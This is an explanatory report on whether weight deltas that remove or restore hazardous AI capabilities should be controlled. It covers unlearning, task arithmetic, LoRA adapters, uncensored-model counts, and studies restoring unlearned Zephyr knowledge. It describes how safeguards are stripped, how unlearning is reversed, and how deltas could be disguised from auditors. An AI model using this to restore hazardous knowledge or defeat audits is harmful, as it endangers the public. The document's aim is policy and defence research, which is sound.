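# Governing weight deltas that can remove or restore hazardous capabilities

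## What a weight delta is and when it can be reversed

A weight delta is the set of numbers that must be added to the weights of one version of an AI model to produce another version. Developers produce deltas whenever they adapt a model to a new job, and most are harmless, but a few matter for safety. Before releasing a model, a developer may try to remove a hazardous capability, meaning one that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyberattack. Removing the capability changes the weights, so it also produces a delta, and adding the same numbers with their signs flipped restores the capability. Governments already restrict some weapons-related technology and, at times, the publication of sensitive research. Whether they should restrict a file of weight differences in a similar way depends first on what the file does, which is mostly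 a matter of arithmetic.

### Weights, training and removal

A modern language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Pre-training comes first and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, using billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning comes later and takes far less computing power. It starts from the pre-trained weights and continues the training on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images. Many researchers reserve the term "base model" for the product of pre-training. With deltas, the term has a broader meaning and covers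 whichever model the delta starts from.

A model's weights don't store its knowledge of virology in separate entries that someone could delete. Developers usually rely instead on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define the goal of unlearning using a set of examples called the forget corpus. After unlearning, the model should show none of the knowledge in the corpus and perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. One simple method adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the corpus, whereas ordinary training would reduce it.

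Unlearning aims to remove a capability, while refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could still fulfil. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes the release of the company's Inkling models, does not count refusals as a durable safeguard because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

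Data filtering removes hazardous material before training, so the model never acquires the capability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages. A keyword list screens every document, and a small trained classifier then checks whether those with two or more listed terms concern the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or word fragments) from otherwise harmless documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

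### Subtracting one model from another

Write the weights before an edit as W_original and the weights after it as W_edited. The delta is

D = W_edited − W_original

and the subtraction runs number by number, each weight against the weight in the same position. A real model has billions of them. Four are enough to show the algebra:

```
  W_original             D               W_edited
[ 0.50  -0.20 ]   [ -0.30   0.05 ]   [ 0.20  -0.15 ]
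[ 0.10   0.80 ] + [  0.00  -0.40 ] = [ 0.10   0.40 ]
```

Any two of these matrices determine the third. Someone with the original model and the delta can add them to get the edited model, and someone with both models can compute the delta. Someone with the edited model and the delta can subtract the delta to recover the original: 0.20 − (−0.30) = 0.50, −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20, and so on for the other entries. If the edit was unlearning, D is the unlearning delta, and subtracting it returns the original model with the hazardous capability intact. The subtraction works regardless of how the edit was made, how much effort it took, or whether anyone understands why it worked.

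A delta applies exactly only to the model it came from, and on public sites it is often unclear which model that is. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named the family they belonged to. A delta may still have some effect on a different base model with the same architecture. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points to earlier work in which the changes from instruction training carried over from one model to another, but this is only a transfer of behaviour and is not guaranteed.

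"Exactly" also needs a qualification, because computers store each weight in a limited number of bits and subtraction can round off the last digits. Engineers who must recover every bit can use an operation called XOR instead, which writes a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If a stretch of the original reads 1011 and the edited version reads 1001, the XOR delta is 0010, and applying 0010 to 1001 yields 1011 again. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to save disk space on sites full of near-duplicate models. In unlearning, the same XOR delta turns the original into the unlearned model and back again, without a change of sign.

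A delta can take less storage than a full model because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. For three models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the differences clustered tightly around zero. When they subtracted Llama from separately trained Mistral models, the differences were much larger and less structured. Adding such a delta to Llama still gives the Mistral model, but the delta is hardly more compact than a whole model.

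### Adding, negating and scaling

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, found a second use for deltas. They took the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained original, called it a task vector, and treated it as a quantity to add, flip or scale:

W_new = W + λD

The experimenter chooses λ. If W is the pre-trained model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Experimenters can also add deltas from different tasks to the same model. With pairs drawn from eight image-recognition tasks, the combined models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task separately.

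To test negation on language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on internet comments rated highly toxic. This raised the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting delta from the original model lowered that share to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random delta of the same size had no effect. Training the model to make the toxic comments less likely eliminated toxic output but ruined its ability to predict ordinary text, raising perplexity above ten billion.

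This negation differs from the reversal in the matrix example, which subtracts D from the *edited* model and so, by definition, recovers the original. Negation subtracts D from the *original* model, which produces a model that nobody has trained. Its behaviour can only be found by testing, so Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trial on held-out data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, similarly warns that when deltas are added, the weights add exactly but the behaviours interact in ways that simple linear models do not predict. Scaling also complicates regulating deltas file by file, because a restoring delta multiplied by 0.95 is a different file but probably has much the same effect.

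### Deltas small enough to email

A full delta holds as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), got round this by restricting the form a change can take. They write the delta for each weight matrix as a product,

D = BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training adjusts only B and A, and the original weights stay frozen. The narrow dimension is the rank. At rank 16, every row of D is a mixture of the same 16 rows, which is a severe restriction, and the bet behind the method is that fine-tuning rarely needs more freedom than that.

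A full delta for a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so each has 65,536 numbers. Together they have 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on a subset of the matrices and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A file of this kind is an adapter. Its owner can store it separately and attach it to the model when needed, or merge it by adding BA to the model's weights. Subtracting BA then recovers the original weights. Some removal methods also produce adapters. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues ran as a comparison, trains low-rank adapters to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful material. If a developer shipped such an adapter unmerged, a user could undo the removal by not loading it. Unlearning that retrains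 every weight cannot be undone this way, and its delta need not be low-rank.

A useful delta can be very small. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised the score of a model with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because one of the paper's tables, drawing on earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2%. The result also depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. When 13 numbers were trained on worked solutions instead, the score reached only 83%. The mathematical skill was probably already in the model and needed very little training to bring it out, so the result doesn't show that 26 bytes could restore lost knowledge of pathogens. But unlearning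 may also leave a hazardous skill in the model, and a very small delta might then bring it back. File size is therefore a poor guide to what a delta can do.

### Reversing an edit and training past it

Only someone who has the delta, or can compute it from the original model, can apply the exact reverse, −D. Someone who has only the unlearned model can instead train it further until the capability returns. If R is the change this training makes, the new model, W_edited + R, need not equal the original, and R need not resemble −D. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples restored unlearned knowledge.

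Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured how far apart R and −D can be. They wrote an edit into the weights of five models to suppress one behaviour, then fine-tuned them on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the examples happened to display that behaviour. On average the edit lost 69% of its effect, although the training had undone only 0.4% of the edit itself. What the training added along the edited direction bore almost no resemblance to what the edit had removed (a mean cosine similarity of 0.071, where 1 would be a perfect match). The behaviour therefore returned through a different change to the weights, with the original edit still in place. A second training set-up, based on human feedback, reduced the edit's effect by only 2%, so further training does not always restore the behaviour. The suppressed behaviour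 was also a habit of response, which may return more easily than a body of technical knowledge.

Studies of removed knowledge also suggest that harmless fine-tuning can restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not overlap with it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), models went through standard removal methods and then 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. On tests of knowledge related to biological and cyber threats, they scored close to what the original model would have scored after the same fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which moves the knowledge into removable modules, was more resistant to this recovery. So someone can produce a restoring delta without meaning to, and may not know that they have.

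Applying the exact reverse of the delta still has one clear advantage over fresh training, because it restores the whole original model, including whatever the unlearning damaged by accident, rather than only what the new training happens to affect.

### Four release situations

How much the secrecy of a delta protects depends on what else is public.

If the developer published the original model before the capability was removed, other people already have copies that contain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that no one can recall weights after release, so publishing a cleaned version later does not change those copies. Anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other and study the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan used such a difference to partly restore dangerous knowledge in an unlearned version of the Zephyr model. Keeping the delta secret protects at most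 the developer's unlearning technique, and only while the edited model also stays private.

Keeping the delta secret matters when only the edited model is public. Since W_original = W_edited − D, anyone who steals the delta can recover the original model exactly. The delta could also be much easier to steal than the original weights. If the removal took the form of a low-rank adapter, the file might be tens of megabytes, while the model is hundreds of gigabytes. A company that secures its original weights but leaves the unlearning delta on a shared drive has therefore left the original model exposed. But secrecy prevents only exact recovery. Outsiders can still train a restoring delta of their own, so secrecy helps only to the extent that this training is harder than copying a file.

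Publishing both the edited model and its delta amounts to publishing the original, because anyone can recover the original by subtracting the delta from the edited model. This could happen without anybody deciding to do it. For example, a company might post the unlearned model, and a research group might later post the delta so that others can study how the unlearning worked. A reviewer who checked each file separately could approve both, because the unlearned model lacks the capability and the delta is not a model and can't answer questions by itself.

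A model that never learned the capability has no unlearning delta to hide, steal or reverse. Filtering the training data can leave a large deficit. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Any delta that restores the capability has to come from training on the kind of material the developer left out, and keeping that delta secret protects the data and labour of whoever did the training. Such a delta is arguably the closest to a weapon design, since it may contain something that no public model does.

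Filtering has limits as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information given in the prompt. They also released the unfiltered models they had trained for comparison, so the public has access to more knowledgeable counterparts of the same shape. Thinking Machines is hopeful about filtering but considers it an open question whether a capable model could work out the withheld information by general reasoning.

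A controlled artifact is a file or item whose possession, transfer or publication the law restricts or makes subject to permission. Deltas fit this category poorly because their sensitivity depends on other files. An unlearning delta can be as dangerous as the secret original model, then become redundant once somebody posts that model, even though the delta itself hasn't changed. When, if ever, should a delta be a controlled artifact?

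## Model diffs and adapters shared publicly since 2023

In early 2023, several research groups fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, into chat assistants. Meta had just released LLaMA to researchers under a licence that barred them from passing the weights on, so the groups published only deltas, the differences between their models' weights and LLaMA's. Users had to supply the base model themselves.

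### Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) fine-tuned the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. They estimated that reproducing their model would cost under $600, and in early tests it behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They later took down the public demo, partly because of "the inadequacies of our content filters". The weights remained available as a diff, calculated by subtracting LLaMA's weights from Alpaca's. According to tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, the group's page on Hugging Face, a user can recover Alpaca by converting Meta's weights to a standard format, downloading the diff and running a script that adds the two.

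LMSYS made Vicuna by training LLaMA on conversations that users had shared online. The group explained in the documentation for its FastChat software that it released the first version as delta weights "to comply with the LLaMA model license". In its *Vicuna Model Card*, LMSYS warns that the delta model "cannot be used directly". CarperAI also released its StableVicuna as delta weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

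OpenAssistant, which had fine-tuned the 30-billion-weight LLaMA, gave the same legal reason but published an XOR file, the bit-by-bit kind of delta. Small errors in the user's copy of the base model can do much more damage with an XOR file than with a subtraction diff. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.20 in the fine-tuned model, but a file conversion has changed the user's LLaMA weight to 0.49976, the next number down in a common 16-bit format. Adding the subtraction diff of −0.30 gives 0.19976, which is close to the correct 0.20. Applying the XOR file gives about 1.40, because the bit patterns of 0.50 and 0.49976 differ in 12 of their 16 places and all 12 errors carry over into the result. OpenAssistant's users therefore had to compare checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file, to confirm that their files matched exactly. The project had tested its process only on Ubuntu,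 a version of Linux, and some Windows users reported that it failed.

### After the base model leaked

Users had to add the Alpaca and Vicuna diffs to LLaMA's weights to get working models. This would have let Meta control who could use them, but LLaMA's weights had already leaked onto file-sharing networks in early March 2023, about a week after Meta announced LLaMA and before Stanford announced Alpaca.

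The tutorial *Getting Vicuna Weights* repeats the notice that the deltas exist to respect Meta's licence, then gives commands for downloading an unofficial copy of LLaMA and the Vicuna delta, both from Hugging Face. Readers could therefore get both sets of weights without dealing with Meta. Hugging Face also hosted unofficial copies of larger LLaMA models, including the compressed version on TheBloke's *LLaMA 33B* page.

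LMSYS also seems to have abandoned the scheme. The Vicuna card links to instructions for applying the deltas for versions 0 and 1.1, but a later copy of those instructions marks the step as necessary only for version 0, which suggests that LMSYS had replaced the newer delta with finished weights. Anyone with both a finished model and its diff can recover the base model, so uploading a rebuilt Alpaca while Stanford's diff is still available in effect publishes LLaMA-7B.

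Everyone involved treated the diff as something its makers could share on their own terms. tatsu-lab put a Creative Commons non-commercial licence on the Alpaca diff, although the file had hardly any use except to reconstruct the full Alpaca weights, which Stanford had no right to distribute. The diff is arguably derived from Meta's weights twice, because it was computed by subtracting them from a model trained on top of them. Whether that infringes any rights is unsettled. The European Open Source AI Index's entry on Alpaca lists the copyright status of the LLaMA base as unclear, and no court is known to have ruled on a diff.

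This gap is tolerable in a private licence, because Meta could choose whether to object, but it would be more serious in a rule meant to contain a hazardous capability. A rule that covered only complete models would not cover an unlearning delta posted separately from its unlearned model. Extending the rule to files used mainly to complete a restricted model would have covered the Alpaca diff, but officials would then have been policing that diff long after LLaMA itself had spread widely.

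Conditions attached to a base model may not carry over to models derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. The paper rightly calls this counter-intuitive, since someone who fine-tunes a model usually has no authority to loosen the terms it came with.

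### What the repositories hold now

People who modify models mostly upload either the whole fine-tuned model or an adapter. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By its March 2026 count, Alibaba's Qwen family had over 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. Constellation Research quotes the company's August report, which counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. When a derivative and its base are both public, the derivative is effectively a delta, because anyone can compute the difference between their weights.

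Adapters are harder to count because tagging them is left to uploaders. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) found 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters of just seven popular base models on 24 November 2026. He also cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories across the site. Among the adapters he could read, the median rank was 16, and the median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 mebibytes, around 1% of the model's size in 16-bit form. The most popular 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads over the previous month.

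Some shared diffs and adapters are made to remove safeguards, and a small adapter can be enough to strip the refusals from a large model. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. These repositories made up under half a percent of the site and had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than a single popular Qwen model.

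To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, and the unmodified models 19.2%. Because the requests covered topics such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation, the result shows how often the models comply but not whether any of them could provide dangerous information.

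Other counts differ because they come from different searches. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separately counts 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 repackaged versions of them, mostly compressed to run on home computers. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 uncensored models by a different method. WNYC's May 2026 radio report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counts only models carrying one popular label for safeguard removal and found over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

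All these figures are rough. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also matches models made for writing fiction, and 10a Labs used a language model to sort its results without checking a sample by hand. The upward trend is still clear enough. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before late 2025, when a tool that automated the work appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

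The counts are an imperfect guide to hazardous capabilities. Removing refusals exposes whatever knowledge a model already contains, while a delta that restores a capability to an unlearned or filtered model has to recover knowledge or supply it. None of the studies counts restoring deltas separately, and someone who made one would have little reason to give it a searchable label.

### What the hosts' rules cover

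ConductAtlas, which archives online platforms' terms, holds a copy of Hugging Face's content policy dated April 2025. The policy bans sexual material involving minors and content that breaks the law, and the company can remove files or suspend accounts. It also requires users to take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, a duty ConductAtlas associates with Australian users. The passages in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also ban malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers.

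The restricted categories that ConductAtlas quotes do not include removing a model's safeguards. Hugging Face could still act under a broader clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, which allows it to moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". The same clause names consent as the core value in such decisions. Consent is a sensible test for a model that imitates a real person, but it is little help in judging an adapter that restores knowledge of pathogens, because the adapter does not depict the people it puts at risk.

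GitHub, where developers share the software that runs these models, has a fairly permissive policy based on how software is used. It permits dual-use security research but forbids direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models with safeguards removed, and classified 411 of them as malicious by design.

### What a host can see and take down

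A host can see an uploaded file's size and format, the account that uploaded it and whatever the uploader has written about it. For most adapters, it can also read a configuration file that gives the rank and the layers affected, although 1,246 of the 8,530 repositories in Kliukovkin's census had no such file in the usual place. Hugging Face works with a security firm to scan uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans protect the downloader's computer, but a delta that restores hazardous capabilities would probably pass them because it is only a table of numbers.

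Finding out what a delta does normally means applying it to the base model and prompting the result, which takes a lot of compute at the scale of a public repository. Sokhansanj tested 20 models out of 8,608 because running the full evaluation on all of them was not computationally feasible, and a host would face hundreds of new Qwen derivatives every couple of days. Testing is impossible when the host has no base model, as would happen if a thief uploaded the unlearning delta for a model whose developer had never released any version of it. Inspecting the weight differences directly may catch some cases, but for now hosts and researchers depend heavily on uploaders' descriptions of their own files. The keyword searches behind most of the counts above would have missed a restoring delta labelled as a writing assistant.

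Users can report hazardous files that the host misses. Under Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, however, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This is a poor way to handle a hazardous file because the discussion can lead more people to it.

Once a host identifies a file, it can delete it, but copies elsewhere are unaffected. Civitai, a site for image-generation models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people after changing its policy in May 2025, and 404 Media traced about 5,000 of them to new uploads on Hugging Face. Shortly before publishing *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models like these. At that point, Hugging Face had not banned any of the prolific uploaders whose accounts Transformer had reviewed.

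Language models have spread in a similar way. 10a Labs found that each original with its safeguards removed had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, usually by a different account. A host can block exact re-uploads by comparing checksums, but compressing a model or scaling a delta changes the checksum. Copies are also stored in other registries. One account responsible for 936 repackagings disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The firm reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many or who removed the account.

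Repackaging and downloads are concentrated in a small number of accounts, which gives hosts more influence than the number of copies suggests. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackagings in the 10a Labs data, and the top 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Closing a handful of accounts would make these models noticeably harder for casual users to find and run, but it would do much less to stop someone who wants one particular file, since they need only a single surviving copy.

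Hosts can best control access to a file before anyone has downloaded it. Hugging Face lets uploaders gate a repository, which requires users to request access, and 207 of the adapter repositories in Kliukovkin's census were gated. But a gate covers only one repository, and Sokhansanj points out that third parties who repost a model often leave out the login its original publisher required. Meta's approval process for LLaMA failed in the same way after a single approved copy leaked.

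## Removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, and what the difference reveals

Most of the weight deltas that people share add something to a model, but one well-studied delta removes knowledge. In early 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and several universities removed much of the biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model. The original was already public and the researchers published the unlearned version too, so anyone could compute the delta by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Others later did, and learned a good deal about what the unlearning had targeted and how much knowledge it had left in place.

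### The benchmark and the unlearning method

At the time, AI companies mostly tested for hazardous knowledge in private, so outsiders had no shared way to tell whether an unlearning method worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the test asked about preliminary or neighbouring knowledge. A model that does badly on it probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine what it knows into a working plan.

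The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls. The public questions seem to be a fair stand-in for more dangerous material, because Zephyr's scores on the public and withheld sets were close to each other both before and after unlearning. The original Zephyr, which anyone could download, could already answer more than half of the withheld questions.

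To go with the test, the team developed an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations in one layer when the text is hazardous, and to leave the activations alone when it isn't. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

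L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed target, a randomly chosen direction multiplied by a scaling factor. The target has no meaning, so the later layers receive something close to noise. L_retain is the average squared distance between the new model's activations and the original's on ordinary text (Wikipedia articles). The developer chooses α to balance the two. RMU changed weights in only three layers, so the delta is zero everywhere else.

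The table gives Zephyr's scores as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Original Zephyr | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

Zephyr lost most of its advantage over guessing on the hazardous biology questions but only one point on general knowledge. It lost much more in nearby subjects, and its score in introductory virology fell to the level of guessing. The chemistry score didn't change because the team never tried to remove chemistry knowledge. They weren't sure the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities. Rival methods did worse. LLMU, for example, cut the biosecurity score only to 59.5% and left the model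 unable to hold a conversation.

Li and colleagues released their datasets, code and models, apart from the 122 questions. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and apply unlearning just before serving a model to customers. They acknowledged that an attacker could easily restore the knowledge if the weights were open.

### Breaking the delta into directions

Nobody can make sense of a delta this size by reading the numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan first break it into simpler parts, using a standard operation called singular value decomposition. It rewrites each matrix of the delta as a sum:

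D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern, v, in the layer's input by pushing the layer's output in one direction, u. The number σ is the strength of the push, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Zhong and Raghunathan use a simple case to explain why the strongest terms should reflect what the model learned. Suppose a layer trains repeatedly on a single input, a. Each training step changes the weights by a column of numbers multiplied by aᵀ. Only the column varies between steps, so the total change is still one column times aᵀ, however long training lasts. The delta is therefore a single term that responds to exactly the input the layer trained on. Real training uses many different inputs, whose effects partly cancel or spread over many terms. But if thousands of examples have something in common, their effects should add up along the same few directions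 and appear among the strongest terms.

To test this, they took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They ran about 30,000 ordinary conversations, with the erased topic filtered out, through each unlearned model and recorded how closely the activations lined up with each direction. They treated any value outside this normal range as suspicious. The method's main attraction is that it needs no examples of the erased material.

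It flagged 95.42% of exchanges on erased topics in a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, which are adapters that disrupt a model's processing of harmful material. It flagged 91.00% in a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36.21% in the unlearned Zephyr. At most 1.79% of ordinary conversations set off a false alarm. It isn't clear why the Zephyr result is so surprisingly weak, since RMU pushes all hazardous text towards one target and should leave an unusually clear direction behind.

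Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to restore some of the performance Zephyr had lost in unlearning. Its biosecurity score rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the lost points. Its cybersecurity score rose from 28.2% to 34.3%, recovering 39%, and its general knowledge hardly changed. The researchers did not train the model on any biology, and a few directions can hold little information, so most of the recovered knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

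The Harry Potter model, by contrast, shows that a delta can be easy to detect but hard to reverse. In one example, the researchers got it to mention Harry Potter again, but it credited the books to R. L. Stine. Its makers had trained it on altered facts, and Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this changed the model more deeply than RMU changes Zephyr.

### Auditing an unexplained delta

The same analysis can help an auditor who has a modified model but no reliable account of how it was modified. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a mixture of real and synthetic conversations through the unlearned models, this time without filtering anything out, and read the ones that aligned most strongly with the leading directions. For the Harry Potter model, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter. The unlearned Zephyr and the circuit-breaker model produced nonsense on the subjects their developers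 had targeted. From this, an auditor who knew nothing about the models could have worked out roughly what each developer had tried to remove.

The researchers then compared three ordinary chat models with their base models. They used a million conversations and a language model to summarise what each direction responded to. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo and Llama 3.1 had one or two each. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The habit is trivial, but nobody seems to have documented it before, and the researchers found it without seeing Qwen's training data.

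Backdoors are a more serious target. A backdoored model drops its safeguards when a prompt contains a secret phrase, which ordinary testing is unlikely to find. In eight of nine set-ups, several of which used low-rank adapters, the method flagged at least 93% of the exchanges containing the phrase. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, apparently because the words in the phrase were common in normal conversation.

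A host such as Hugging Face could use this audit on suspicious uploads, but it would find only behaviour that the test conversations bring out. An auditor looking for restored knowledge of pathogens would have to include conversations about pathogens. Even then, finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, yet none of the model's directions had a political label. A maker who knows about the method can also disguise a model so that the subtraction yields nonsense, although the difference would then be suspiciously large.

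Flipping the sign of D doesn't change its singular directions, so the decomposition looks the same for an unlearning delta and its exact reverse. An auditor trying to catch restoring deltas can use the directions to identify which subject a delta concerns, but still has to run the model to find out whether the delta removes or restores knowledge of that subject.

### Deletion or suppression

How much a restoring delta has to contain depends on whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only blocks access to it.

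The original RMU experiments gave mixed evidence on whether RMU removes hazardous knowledge. Classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations barely beat guessing on the hazardous questions. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from an unlearned model after 2,500. But fine-tuning on the cybersecurity texts restored the lost score, and Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

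Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for forgetting that is both permanent and limited to its target. They made models forget arXiv abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained them to see what came back. Mild RMU cut accuracy on the forgotten text from about 79% to 48.9%, and retraining brought it back to 79.8%. A stronger version cut it to 22.1%, but it still recovered to 78.5%. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, with accuracy falling to 2.3% and recovering to 45.5%. But it also cut accuracy on the text the model was supposed to keep from 65.5% to 5.1%.

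Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten text to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In the main experiments, however, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance, so this result is probably weak evidence that the method would withstand an attacker who has some of the removed material. The model also lost 14 points on text it was meant to keep, a large loss for forgetting that they call only "seemingly" irreversible.

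Recovery after retraining is hard to interpret when the training data includes the forgotten text, since the model may be learning it again. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining a model only on unrelated text, and its score on the forgotten material rose from 0% to 65.66%. But part of that rise may be a return of general competence, because the unlearning had severely damaged the model's overall performance.

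Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that the first set gave no help in guessing. Any knowledge of the second set that returned must have been in the weights all along. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on that set. This is the strongest evidence that the unlearning methods of the time mostly suppressed knowledge rather than removing it.

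Nobody can tell whether a fact has been removed from a large language model by looking at its weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to make this possible. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise when any of several logical clauses was true, such as "inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Every clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer, so the researchers could erase a clause and check whether its pattern had gone.

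Two common methods stopped the network from recognising the clause but left the pattern almost unchanged. They were gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the target, and subtracting a task vector, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic comments. With both, the pattern moved by less than 0.02 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. Training on the *other* clauses then restored recognition of the erased one in 83% of cases after task-vector subtraction and 46% after gradient ascent. Nearly all of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original erasure, as though the training were reversing it.

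Glass and colleagues found almost the reverse in language models, where a suppressed behavior returned through a different change to the weights. Their result is probably the better guide to real models, because the toy networks store each clause in a small number of weights, which leaves few other ways for suppressed behavior to return.

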